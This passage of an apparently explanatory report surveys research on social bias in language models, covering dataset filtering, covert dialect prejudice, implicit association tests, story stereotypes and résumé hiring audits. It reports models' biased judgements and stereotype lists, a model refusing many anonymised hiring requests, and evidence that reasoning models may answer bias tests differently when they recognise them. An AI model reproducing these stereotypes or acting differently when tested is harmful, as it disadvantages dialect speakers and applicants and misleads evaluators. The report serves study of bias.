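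They also estimated that the list removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of pages in white-aligned English. The 42 percent figure is uncertain because it depends on software that guesses a page's dialect. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same software on C4 and showed some of the pages it labeled as African American English to native speakers, who found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters, and most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American English.

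Classifiers can pick up a bias against a dialect from the people who label their examples. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on a widely used set of about 25,000 labelled tweets. Among tweets that the labellers had not called offensive, it wrongly marked 46.3 percent of those in African American English as offensive, against 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English. Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, gave "I saw him yesterday" 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday", an ordinary phrase in African American English, 95 percent. In Sap and colleagues' experiment with dialect notes, described earlier, three-quarters of the labellers said they were white. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and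 found a bias in the same direction in each. A developer who filters a corpus with such a classifier passes the labellers' bias on to the next model.

### What filtering does to the finished model

There is a strong case for filtering toxic text out of training data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 without the pages that Perspective had scored as highly toxic. With the strictest filter, the chance that a model would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts at a harmless opening fell from 44 to 17 percent. Human raters also found the filtered models' text less toxic, including when the opening was a tweet in African American English, so filtering could benefit minority users too.

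Leaving everything in would also cause harm. In a sample that Dodge and colleagues checked, most of the removed pages about lesbians and gay men were offensive or sexual, and a model trained on them would probably link those groups more closely with pornography. Deas and colleagues report that over a quarter of the African American English texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to imitate, though their annotators hardly agreed on which ones. Developers also can't rely on general quality filters to remove harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that a filter favouring text that resembles Wikipedia kept about 90 percent of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

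The strictest filter left only 22 percent of the pages, and the model trained on them predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering raised the model's loss more on text about female actors than male ones, and more on text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans, with the largest rise for Hispanic Americans. The loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on white-aligned tweets. Even the unfiltered model was worse at predicting the African American English tweets, typically giving the correct next token a probability of about 0.4 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for white-aligned tweets.

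*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports a similar pattern for other ways of making a model less toxic. The stronger the detoxification, the worse the model handled African American English. Filtering may also leave a model less able to recognise abuse, according to work summarised in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023).

A filter can block nearly all text about a group while barely raising the model's loss on that text. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter applied to a model's output lets through at least a fraction ε of the model's texts, the loss on a text of n tokens rises by at most −(1/n) × ln ε per token. Suppose the filter blocks 99 of every 100 texts about female actors, so ε is 0.01. The loss on a 500-token text then rises by at most about 0.009 per token, even though the model's users would almost never see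 such a text. A small gap in loss therefore doesn't rule out bias, though a large one is evidence of it.

These experiments used small models by today's standards, and the strictest filter removed far more text than a word list does. None of the studies here trained a recent large model with and without one of the audited filters and compared how well it served the affected groups. Training data with trillions of tokens will still contain plenty of mentions of women after a filter removes 4 percent of them. Filtering probably harms small groups more, because there is less text about them to begin with. Post-training might make up for some of the loss.

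Outsiders can't run that comparison on most commercial models, because developers rarely publish their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 don't describe any harm filtering before training. In its report on the Gemma models, Google says it used both rules and classifiers to remove harmful text, but doesn't say which ones.

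## Dialect and association tests that find bias after safety training

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, overwhelmingly rejects statements such as "women are bad at managing people". *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a less direct test, in which GPT-4 wrote profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. It was more likely to give management to Ben. This kind of bias is called covert because it shows in a model's associations or decisions even though the model rejects the stereotype when asked about it directly.

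Safety training, the part of post-training that discourages harmful answers, deals mainly with direct statements. To test for bias that models don't state directly, several teams have borrowed methods that linguists and psychologists developed to study prejudice in people who avoid voicing it.

### The same tweet in two dialects

Since the 1960s, linguists have played listeners recordings of one speaker using two languages or dialects and asked what sort of person each voice belongs to. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to text in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into a prompt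 that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability the model assigned to various next words.

For an adjective x, the score is an average over all pairs of tweets:

score(x) = average of log [ P(x | African American English) / P(x | standard English) ]

The score is zero if the dialect makes no difference and positive if x is more probable after African American English. This is a paired test, which changes only a group cue and compares the responses. A second version used unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because people who speak differently also tend to write about different things. The results were broadly the same.

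The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun at Princeton in 1933, in which Americans picked from a list the five words that best described an ethnic group. Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models about African Americans directly. The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) lists the five strongest associations for each model.

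| Model | Asked about African Americans | Given text in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

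Unlike GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had post-training with human feedback. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the direct associations improved significantly from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, reaching 1.05. The dialect associations moved from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues accurately write that feedback training "exacerbates" the gap between the two, but the gap grew because the direct associations improved. The experiment doesn't show that feedback made the dialect prejudice worse. It also compares only one pair of commercial models, which may have differed in other ways.

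The paper's most quoted claim is that the models' dialect stereotypes were more negative than any that experiments had ever recorded in people, including those from 1933. The comparison is inexact because the people in those studies described a named group, while the models responded to a way of writing. Nobody knows how the 1933 participants would have rated the tweets.

The researchers then asked the models to match speakers with jobs. The models were slightly less likely to match speakers of African American English with any job at all, and least likely to match them with psychologist, professor or economist. The jobs most strongly linked to the dialect included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Across 65 occupations, the strength of a job's link to the dialect accounted for about a fifth of the variation in prestige.

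In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose to convict 68.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. These results show that dialect alone can change which option a model ranks first. They don't estimate real conviction or sentencing rates, because courts don't decide cases on evidence such as a tweet about bad dreams.

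### Retests on newer models

All 12 model versions in that study are now old, but *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs to test three later models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4). Each model wrote a score from 1 to 5 for each of 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. All three gave the standard English versions higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones.

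The study reports the gaps as Cohen's d, the average difference between the paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For how articulate a tweet was, d ranged from 0.59 to 0.69 when the models scored each tweet separately. A model would have a d of about 0.65 if it scored the African American English version one point lower in three pairs out of ten and the same in the other seven. For determination, d was below 0.2 in every model.

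Putting the two versions side by side in one prompt widened most of the gaps. In DeepSeek-V3, d rose by 52 percent on average, and every trait except determination showed a large effect. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama. When an employer uses a model to rank applicants against each other, the task is closer to this side-by-side test than to scoring each version separately.

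Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. This made DeepSeek-V3 and the small GPT-4 more biased when the tweets were side by side, which the team presents as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues asked for opinions of African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues asked for scores for a text with its dialect named, and a model could easily praise the group and still lower the text's score.

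Language models also stereotype speakers of dialects that have no link to race. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) reports that models including GPT-5 and Llama rated speakers of German dialects less favourably than speakers of standard German. This raises the question of how much of the American result reflects race and how much the low prestige of a dialect. Hofmann and colleagues had tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and concluded that a general dislike of dialect could not explain their findings.

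Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada designed a study to separate race from prestige. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in standard American English, African American English, standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. The two Nigerian varieties differ in prestige but not in the speakers' nationality, so a gap between them is hard to attribute to race. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that ten models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, producing more than half a million scores for words such as "reliable" and "shady". The models linked different dialects to different stereotypes.

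Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that the bias lies in the probabilities of words rather than the final text, so ordinary testing will miss it. This is a problem for tests that look at one answer at a time. If "irresponsible" has a 2 percent chance after one dialect and a 1 percent chance after another, a tester who reads a few answers in each will probably not notice the difference. But the scores in Kondapally and colleagues' study were written output and differed by dialect, so output tests can find the bias if they compare enough matched pairs.

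### Word pairings and forced choices

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure associations that people may not report. Participants sort words or pictures as fast as they can using two keys, each assigned to two categories. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of Bai and colleagues' study, notes that participants typically respond faster when "black" shares a key with "unpleasant" than when it shares one with "pleasant".

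A chatbot has no reaction time in this sense, so Bai and colleagues measured its choices instead. In their word association test, they give the model a shuffled list of words and two labels, and ask it to write one label next to each word. The bias score is the sum of the shares of words on each side that received the stereotyped label, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and random answers average zero.

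In one example, GPT-4 had to label 16 words "black" or "white". It labeled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant ones "black", for a score of 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1. In another, it labeled five of seven sciences "boy" and five of seven humanities "girl", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. On a standard benchmark of questions that lack the information needed to answer them, the same model correctly replied "not enough info" 98 percent of the time.

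The full study tested eight post-trained models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of them. They showed none for Asian or Hispanic names, and their bias on sexual orientation favoured gay people. Larger models tended to show more bias.

The second test asks the model to divide two roles between two people, as in the example of Julia and Ben's workshops. Bai and colleagues used this format because psychologists have found that comparing two candidates reveals more bias than judging each alone. The models favoured the stereotyped division on 19 of 21 topics, though less strongly than in the word test. They refused about a fifth of these prompts but none of the word lists, so safety training had some effect on the decisions.

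Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this reasoning can change which labels they choose. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) reran the word association test on newer models, using 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study. The table gives the average scores.

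| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1; o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

A model would score 0.59 by giving about 80 percent of the words their stereotyped label, and 0.18 by giving 59 percent of them that label. The OpenAI figures compare two different models, so reasoning may not explain that whole drop. The Claude result is the most convincing because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model.

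They then repeated the experiment with words unrelated to social groups, such as "cause", a neutral word that usually appears near bad things like damage or illness. Reasoning did not weaken those associations. A plausible explanation is that, when a model can reason before answering, it recognises a list about race and guilt as a stereotype test and answers according to its safety training. If so, the associations would still be there when it did not recognise the test.

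*Aligned but Blind* (2025) makes a related argument about models without reasoning. It compares versions of Llama 3 70B with and without safety training, and concludes that this training increases implicit bias by making the model less aware of race. In a bare list of words, "black" could be just a colour, and a model that reads it that way may not apply what it learned about avoiding racism.

### Stereotypes across thousands of stories

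Stories are a more natural thing to ask a chatbot for than word lists. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a low income or a religion, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. Combining 79 facts with 36 situations gave 2,844 stories per model in each language. Other models then read the stories and recorded the character's age, job, education and other attributes. Most of the team works for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems.

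They measured associations with a quantity called lift:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

Here a is the fact in the prompt and b is something the model added. The team kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2 and asked 247 people in the UK whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype. Pooling all the languages gave 784 associations, and the raters judged 118 of them harmful. Every model produced between 20 and 45 of the harmful associations. The models included the latest systems of spring 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which score close to perfect on older bias benchmarks. Larger and more capable models did no better.

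All 23 models put non-binary characters disproportionately in the arts. When the prompt gave the character a job in business, finance or law, 12 models made the character Jewish unusually often, with a lift of 8.8 in Le Jeune and colleagues' published summary. Some of the other "harmful" associations are fairly mild, such as conservatives being retired. Others reflect real statistics. People on low incomes have less schooling on average, but the raters could still object to a model that repeatedly makes poor characters uneducated.

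The stereotypes also changed with the language of the prompt. Roughly half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. They linked living in the countryside with illiteracy almost only in languages that the researchers associate with developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations, although Dutch belongs to a different language family, so culture probably matters more than grammar. A developer who tests only in English would miss many of these associations. The British raters may also have missed some, since a stereotype that is obvious in Hindi or Arabic may mean nothing to them.

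### What raters cannot see

Even with a lift of 8.8, only 8.8 percent of characters in business, finance or law would be Jewish if 1 percent of all characters were. More than nine in ten stories about those characters would show no sign of the association, and a single story about a Jewish banker is not necessarily objectionable. The bias is visible only across many stories, so people who rate answers during post-training have little chance of noticing it when they see one answer, or two answers to the same prompt.

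Hofmann and colleagues point out that common sets of feedback data contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of African American English and standard English equally. Raters can mark down an insult to Black people, but when they see a slightly cool assessment of someone's writing, they can't tell that the same thought in standard English would have earned a warmer one. Training on their feedback therefore changes a model's answers to questions about race but is unlikely to alter its associations, most of which it formed in pretraining.

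Kondapally and colleagues tried to fix this by training Llama 3.1 8B to give the African American English version of each tweet the same scores it had given the standard English version. When the model scored tweets separately, the gap between dialects shrank for half of the 12 traits but grew for others, including intelligence. Results were also mixed when the model scored the two versions side by side, a format not used in training. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the effect varied with the wording of the instruction and from run to run.

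Le Jeune and colleagues also found that telling models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but telling them to write diverse and inclusive characters did not. Developers cannot rely on a model to catch its own stereotypes either. When the researchers asked the 23 models to rate the associations for harm, their ratings agreed moderately well with those of the human panel, yet every model had produced associations that it rated as harmful. The models rated associations about gender more strictly than people did, and those about income, education, age and religion more leniently. They also produced the most harmful associations about several of the subjects they rated leniently.

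### Knowledge, difficulty or prejudice

A sceptic could say that these tests only show that models have learned what the stereotypes are. A model must learn that people associate women with weddings to interpret novels or recognise a sexist joke, and a prompt to pair "wedding" with "Ben" or "Julia" is likely to elicit that association. Psychologists have had a similar debate about the human test for years. Apsel and Jones describe growing support for the view that it detects patterns people have absorbed from their surroundings, whatever they personally believe.

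The objection works well against the word lists, especially pairs such as "dark" and "light", which have good and bad associations unrelated to skin and which reasoning hardly affected. Researchers can also avoid much of the argument by making no claims about a model's attitudes. For example, *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) uses associations only to diagnose errors in content moderation, and doesn't assume that a model has anything like a subconscious. The important question is then whether the associations affect how the model treats people.

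A second innocent explanation is that models are worse at predicting African American English, so they may call a tweet incoherent because they have trouble processing it. Two of Hofmann and colleagues' results count against this. Larger models processed the dialect better, so they should have shown less prejudice against its speakers if difficulty were the cause, but they showed more. Adding random errors to Standard English also did not produce the same stereotypes. Difficulty is harder to rule out in the newer study by Kondapally and colleagues, which asked about the content of the tweets rather than their writers. Some of its largest gaps were in how articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated a tweet seemed. Many people would also call an informal tweet unsophisticated, which is a judgement about style, but it is harder to defend rating the tweet as less intelligent than a Standard English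 version with the same meaning.

Some evidence suggests that associations carry over into decisions, but it comes mostly from artificial tasks. Bai and colleagues report that their word scores correlate with biased decisions, but they designed each decision task to match a word test, which makes some correlation likely. Their prompts also required the model to give each person a different role, usually with little other information. This is a fair way to detect a leaning, since an unbiased model would split the roles evenly, but a manager with two full CVs has more relevant information to base a choice on. Hofmann and colleagues' tests of job and verdict decisions have the same weakness, because the models judged each person from a single short text.

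*Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a more realistic case, a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI scored speakers in interviews and tests. Speakers from China and Nigeria got lower scores than speakers from the US and Britain, although they all read out identical text. Misheard words could explain some of the gap, but they would still lower an applicant's score.

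None of these studies observed a working product turning away a real tenant or applicant. Hofmann and colleagues say this might happen, for example, in a hiring system that reads applicants' social media posts. The company running such a system could test it by submitting the same posts in both dialects, which would require a few hundred translations and no access to the model's internals. Orji recommends that any organisation deploying a language model for public use run this kind of test before launch, in the dialects its users speak.

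## Hiring experiments with reversed preferences and new stereotypes

US employers contact applicants with distinctively white names more often than applicants with distinctively Black names, even when their applications are otherwise identical. A model that had only learned to imitate employers would do the same, and one model from 2023 does. Most newer models in the same test show either no clear preference or a preference for distinctively Black names. In a separate experiment, models came to favour some invented groups for certain jobs, although those groups could not have appeared in their training text.

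### One résumé under two names

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models with a method from labour economics. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) had answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés, and those with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues replaced the employer with a language model. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, making 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The model, in the role of a hiring manager, read one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. The temperature was set to zero, so the model always gave its most likely answer.

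GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. Those pairs can't contribute to a gap. In 953 pairs only the white-named candidate got a yes, and in 443 only the Black-named candidate did. The gap in callback rates is therefore:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 ≈ 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

If race made no difference, the 1,396 split decisions should fall about evenly, with 698 on each side. A calculation called McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

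χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a figure above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so it can't explain 186. The four pairs for each advertisement are not fully independent, but the result held when the researchers allowed for that.

The 2.12-point gap is small or large depending on the comparison. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91 percent of all candidates, so those with white-sounding names got only about 2 percent more callbacks, compared with 50 percent more in the 2004 experiment. But it rejected roughly 10 percent of the Black-named candidates and 8 percent of the white-named ones, so a Black-sounding name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter. Gao and colleagues say the gap exceeds the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large US employers in 2022. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026)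 gives the result of that experiment as 2.1 points, which would make the model's gap about equal to the employers'.

### What one applicant can see

The model rejected around 2,400 Black-named candidates, and 953 of them would have got an interview under the white name. A real applicant would see only the rejection, so she couldn't tell whether she would have got an interview under the white name.

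Even if she somehow reran her application under a white-sounding name and got a yes, that wouldn't show a pattern, because the same swap turned a yes into a no in 443 pairs. Applying for more jobs wouldn't help her much either. Over 100 applications, she would lose about two interviews to the gap on average, on top of about eight rejections she would get anyway. An auditor would need around a thousand pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap this size. The employer or the software's maker can run that many in an afternoon, but an applicant usually has no access to the system. This is one difficulty for people who sue, as in the case against the software company Workday.

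### The opposite gap in later models

The table gives the gaps in percentage points for eight of the models. A plus sign means the model favoured white-sounding or male names, and a minus sign means it favoured Black-sounding or female names. A dagger marks gaps that remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
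|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12† | +1.92† |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −5.80† |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61† | −1.85† |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01† | −0.84† |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 | −0.53† |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04† | −2.12† |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60† | −0.67† |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, seven clearly favoured Black-sounding names. Another two leaned the same way by margins that could be due to chance, and four showed no clear gap. Nine of the 12 later models tested for gender clearly favoured women. None of the later models significantly favoured white or male names.

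GPT-oss-120b accepted 13 percent of candidates in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, although the advertisements, the instructions and the kinds of candidate were supposed to be the same. Something may have changed between the two runs. Such a change wouldn't create a gap within pairs, but the difference in acceptance rates suggests that the size of these gaps depends on details of the set-up.

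A gap near zero also doesn't mean that a model ignores names. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but those pairs split almost evenly, 871 to 904. Some of the differences may be random, since models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, even at temperature zero.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied this kind of instability. They had four models write nearly a million short summaries of résumés that differed only in the name. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth about how well the person suited the job. Two models scored the candidates out of ten. In 9 to 10 percent of comparisons, changing the name changed whether a candidate reached a score of 6 when the scoring model was given only the fourth sentence. With the full summary, the figure was about 4 percent.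 No group consistently gained or lost from the summaries, so an audit comparing group averages would find nothing wrong.

Much of this instability has little to do with names. Among the cases where a new name changed the wording of the fourth sentence most, 72 to 88 percent also changed a lot when the researchers ran the same name twice. The decision for those applicants is close to arbitrary, which is unfair but is not social bias. An employer could find most of these cases by running each application twice, then send the unstable ones to a person.

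### Other countries, prompts and outcomes

The preference for women also appears in Japanese. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. The models scored candidates out of ten, and women averaged 0.16 points more than men with the same résumé. The advantage was similar for doctors, finance managers, nurses and secretaries. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model without a clear preference. Claude had rewritten the résumés from American ones, so the experiment is a better test of the Japanese language and format than of Japanese careers.

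Hoffstedde and colleagues then told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender. The advantage went from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could be chance. Karvonen and Marks (2025), whose work Keita and colleagues summarise, also found that simple anti-bias instructions failed once the prompt included realistic context, leaving gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing the name ended the gap in the Japanese test because it made the two versions identical, but in practice a résumé can reveal gender in other ways. GPT-4o also refused 42 percent of the requests in which a privacy marker replaced the name.

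Some audits find no consistent preference. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested for caste bias in *Can AI Judge You?* by adding surnames to résumés for 14 jobs. They compared the scores for surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, with the scores for other surnames, and found no significant difference across four models. Some individual differences were large. One model scored the same résumé 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". But the researchers picked out such cases after seeing the results, and some went in the opposite direction, so they are evidence of instability rather than caste bias.

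*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes another negative result, from Vohra and Ravikiran. They fixed their analysis in advance and tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Switching between rating and ranking candidates made about as much difference as the candidates' groups did.

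Results also depend on the outcome measured. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent. But the versions differed in wording as well as name, with words such as "decisive" in the men's résumés and "empathetic" in the women's, to imitate how people often describe men and women.

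In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers swapped the wording and the identity line (name, title and pronouns) separately. The masculine wording raised the pay estimate in every model. A man's identity line raised it by 1.2 to 1.5 percent in three models when they answered as an ordinary recruiter, but raised it in only one when they answered as a senior expert. The identity line had no clear effect on GPT-4o-mini in either role, so that model's pay gap seems to come from the wording.

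DeepSeek's models favoured women for interviews in one study and, in the role of an ordinary recruiter, gave men higher salary estimates in another. The studies may have used different versions, but the results needn't conflict even if they didn't. A salary estimate is partly a forecast of what employers pay, and men are paid more on average. The model may be accurate and still biased, like the model that calls most doctors "he", and an employer who based offers on its estimates would offer men more.

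### Does post-training explain the reversal?

Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced a preference for white names found in their pretraining data, that post-training then pushed later models past neutrality (usually called overcorrection), and that better methods have since brought them back towards it. Their data fit this account but hardly test it. They tested only one model from 2023, and it differs from the later ones in its data, size and design as well as its post-training. They also switched off reasoning for GPT-5.4-mini, their main example of the return to neutrality, and reasoning can change a model's answers on bias tests.

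GPT-3.5 doesn't fit the account well. In JobFair, a 2024 benchmark that Hoffstedde and colleagues describe, it was biased against men in all the industries tested. Either OpenAI's versions of GPT-3.5 behaved differently, or the prompt and the résumés can reverse the gap within a single model generation.

Other evidence does point to a common cause in recent models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that models don't mention when they explain their decisions. Across six models and three tasks, all 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. According to the paper, overcorrection is one hypothesis, and a clean test would compare a pretrained model with its post-trained version, keeping everything else about their training the same.

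Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, come close to that test with ten pairs of pretrained and post-trained models. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates for jobs in 177 occupations. The candidates differed in both qualifications and group, and the researchers used regression to separate the two effects. The table shows what their estimates imply for a choice between two equally qualified candidates, where 50 percent would mean no preference.

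| Choice | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| A woman over a man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| A Black candidate over a white one | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| A disabled candidate over a non-disabled one | 49.1% | 47.8% |

Post-training strengthened the preference for women and for Black candidates about fivefold. This is the best evidence so far that post-training contributes to the gaps in newer models. But the pretrained models already slightly favored women and Black candidates, so post-training enlarged an existing preference rather than reversing one. These models therefore provide no support for the first step in Gao and colleagues' account. Keita and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 has been retired, so a similar comparison on that model is now unlikely.

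Part of the growth in bias, including the fivefold increase, may come from the models learning to use the résumés at all. The pretrained models hardly responded to anything in them, including the qualifications, and chose almost at random. After post-training, the weight they gave to each qualification rose to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its earlier level. Relative to qualifications, gender counts for only 10 to 50 percent more than before, and the disability penalty counts for less than it did. The full penalty will still affect hiring, because employers will use the post-trained model.

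Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's gender, race and disability in a block of personal information, whereas Gao and colleagues used only names. A model may respond to a stated race as it would to an equal-opportunities form, and a name might not have the same effect. Repeating the ten comparisons with names would be useful.

Their explanation for the different treatment of disability is plausible but tentative. The safety examples used to post-train Olmo 3 include 34 percent fewer conversations advocating equality for disabled people than conversations advocating gender equality, and 40 percent fewer than conversations advocating racial equality. With only three groups to compare, many other differences between them could explain the result.

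None of these studies shows what the developers intended. A company might have tried only to stop its model from insulting women and Black people, and created the hiring preference as a side effect. If so, the preference is an unintentional bias caused by an effort to reduce bias.

### How decisions can change while stereotypes stay

As described earlier, stereotype scores rise early in pretraining and hardly move afterwards. Hiring preferences can still change a lot in the same period because the two kinds of test measure different things. A stereotype links a group to particular jobs or traits, while a hiring gap is a difference between two groups for the same job.

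A toy example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model rates Ben 5 for management and 3 for weddings, and Julia 4 for management and 5 for weddings. Asked to divide the two workshops between them, as in the test by Bai and colleagues, it compares the totals. Giving Ben management and Julia weddings scores 5 + 5 = 10, and the reverse scores 4 + 3 = 7, so it chooses the stereotyped division.

Suppose post-training adds 2 points to all of Julia's ratings. The totals become 12 and 9, and the model still sends Julia to the wedding workshop. But if an employer asks it to choose one of them as a manager, Julia now wins by 6 to 5. When the model has to give each person a different role, a general bonus for women adds the same amount to both totals and doesn't change the assignment, but the bonus counts in full when they compete for the same role.

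Post-training seems to have had roughly this effect on Olmo 3's stories, in which women became more common while the occupations kept much the same order. Gadhia and colleagues also wrote prompts that stated the character's gender, and measured how favourably each story portrayed that character. Post-training made the portrayals less favourable for both sexes, but the drop was smaller for women.

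The explanation is still a conjecture for hiring, because none of these studies ran both kinds of test on the same model before and after post-training. But it suggests that an employer can't use a good result on one kind of test to predict the result on the other.

### A hiring game with invented groups

All the biases described so far could have come from the training data, whether web text or examples of good answers. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can also form a bias from its own experience. They borrowed a game from psychology in which the player advises the mayor of an imaginary city on hiring. The residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one applicant from each group. The player picks an applicant, learns at once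 whether the hire succeeded, and gets a point if it did.

The 20 jobs fall into four classes, according to the competence and warmth people expect of the workers. Doctors and professors are in one class, lawyers and bankers in another, childcare aides and receptionists in a third, and janitors and cashiers in the last. The player doesn't know that every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job.

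Suppose the first vacancy is for a doctor. The model has no information about the groups and picks the Tufa applicant, who succeeds. The second vacancy is for a janitor, and the model picks the Weki applicant, who also succeeds. The third is for a professor. The model's closest evidence is that a Tufa did well as a doctor, so it picks another Tufa, and there is a 90 percent chance that the result will seem to confirm its choice.

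In the fourth round, a Reku fails as a lawyer. A hire from any group would fail one time in ten, but the model now has a reason to avoid hiring Reku as lawyers or bankers. It hires an Aima for the next such vacancy, the Aima succeeds, and the model keeps hiring Aima for those jobs. By round 20, the Tufa may have a long record of success as doctors and professors, while the Weki have no record in those jobs because the model has never hired one.

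Nothing in the game corrects this. Every strategy, including choosing at random, earns 36 points on average, so repeating early choices doesn't lower the model's expected score. To discover that the groups are equal, the model would have to pick applicants its earlier results don't favor. Researchers call this exploration, as opposed to exploiting what has already worked.

### Measuring the segregation

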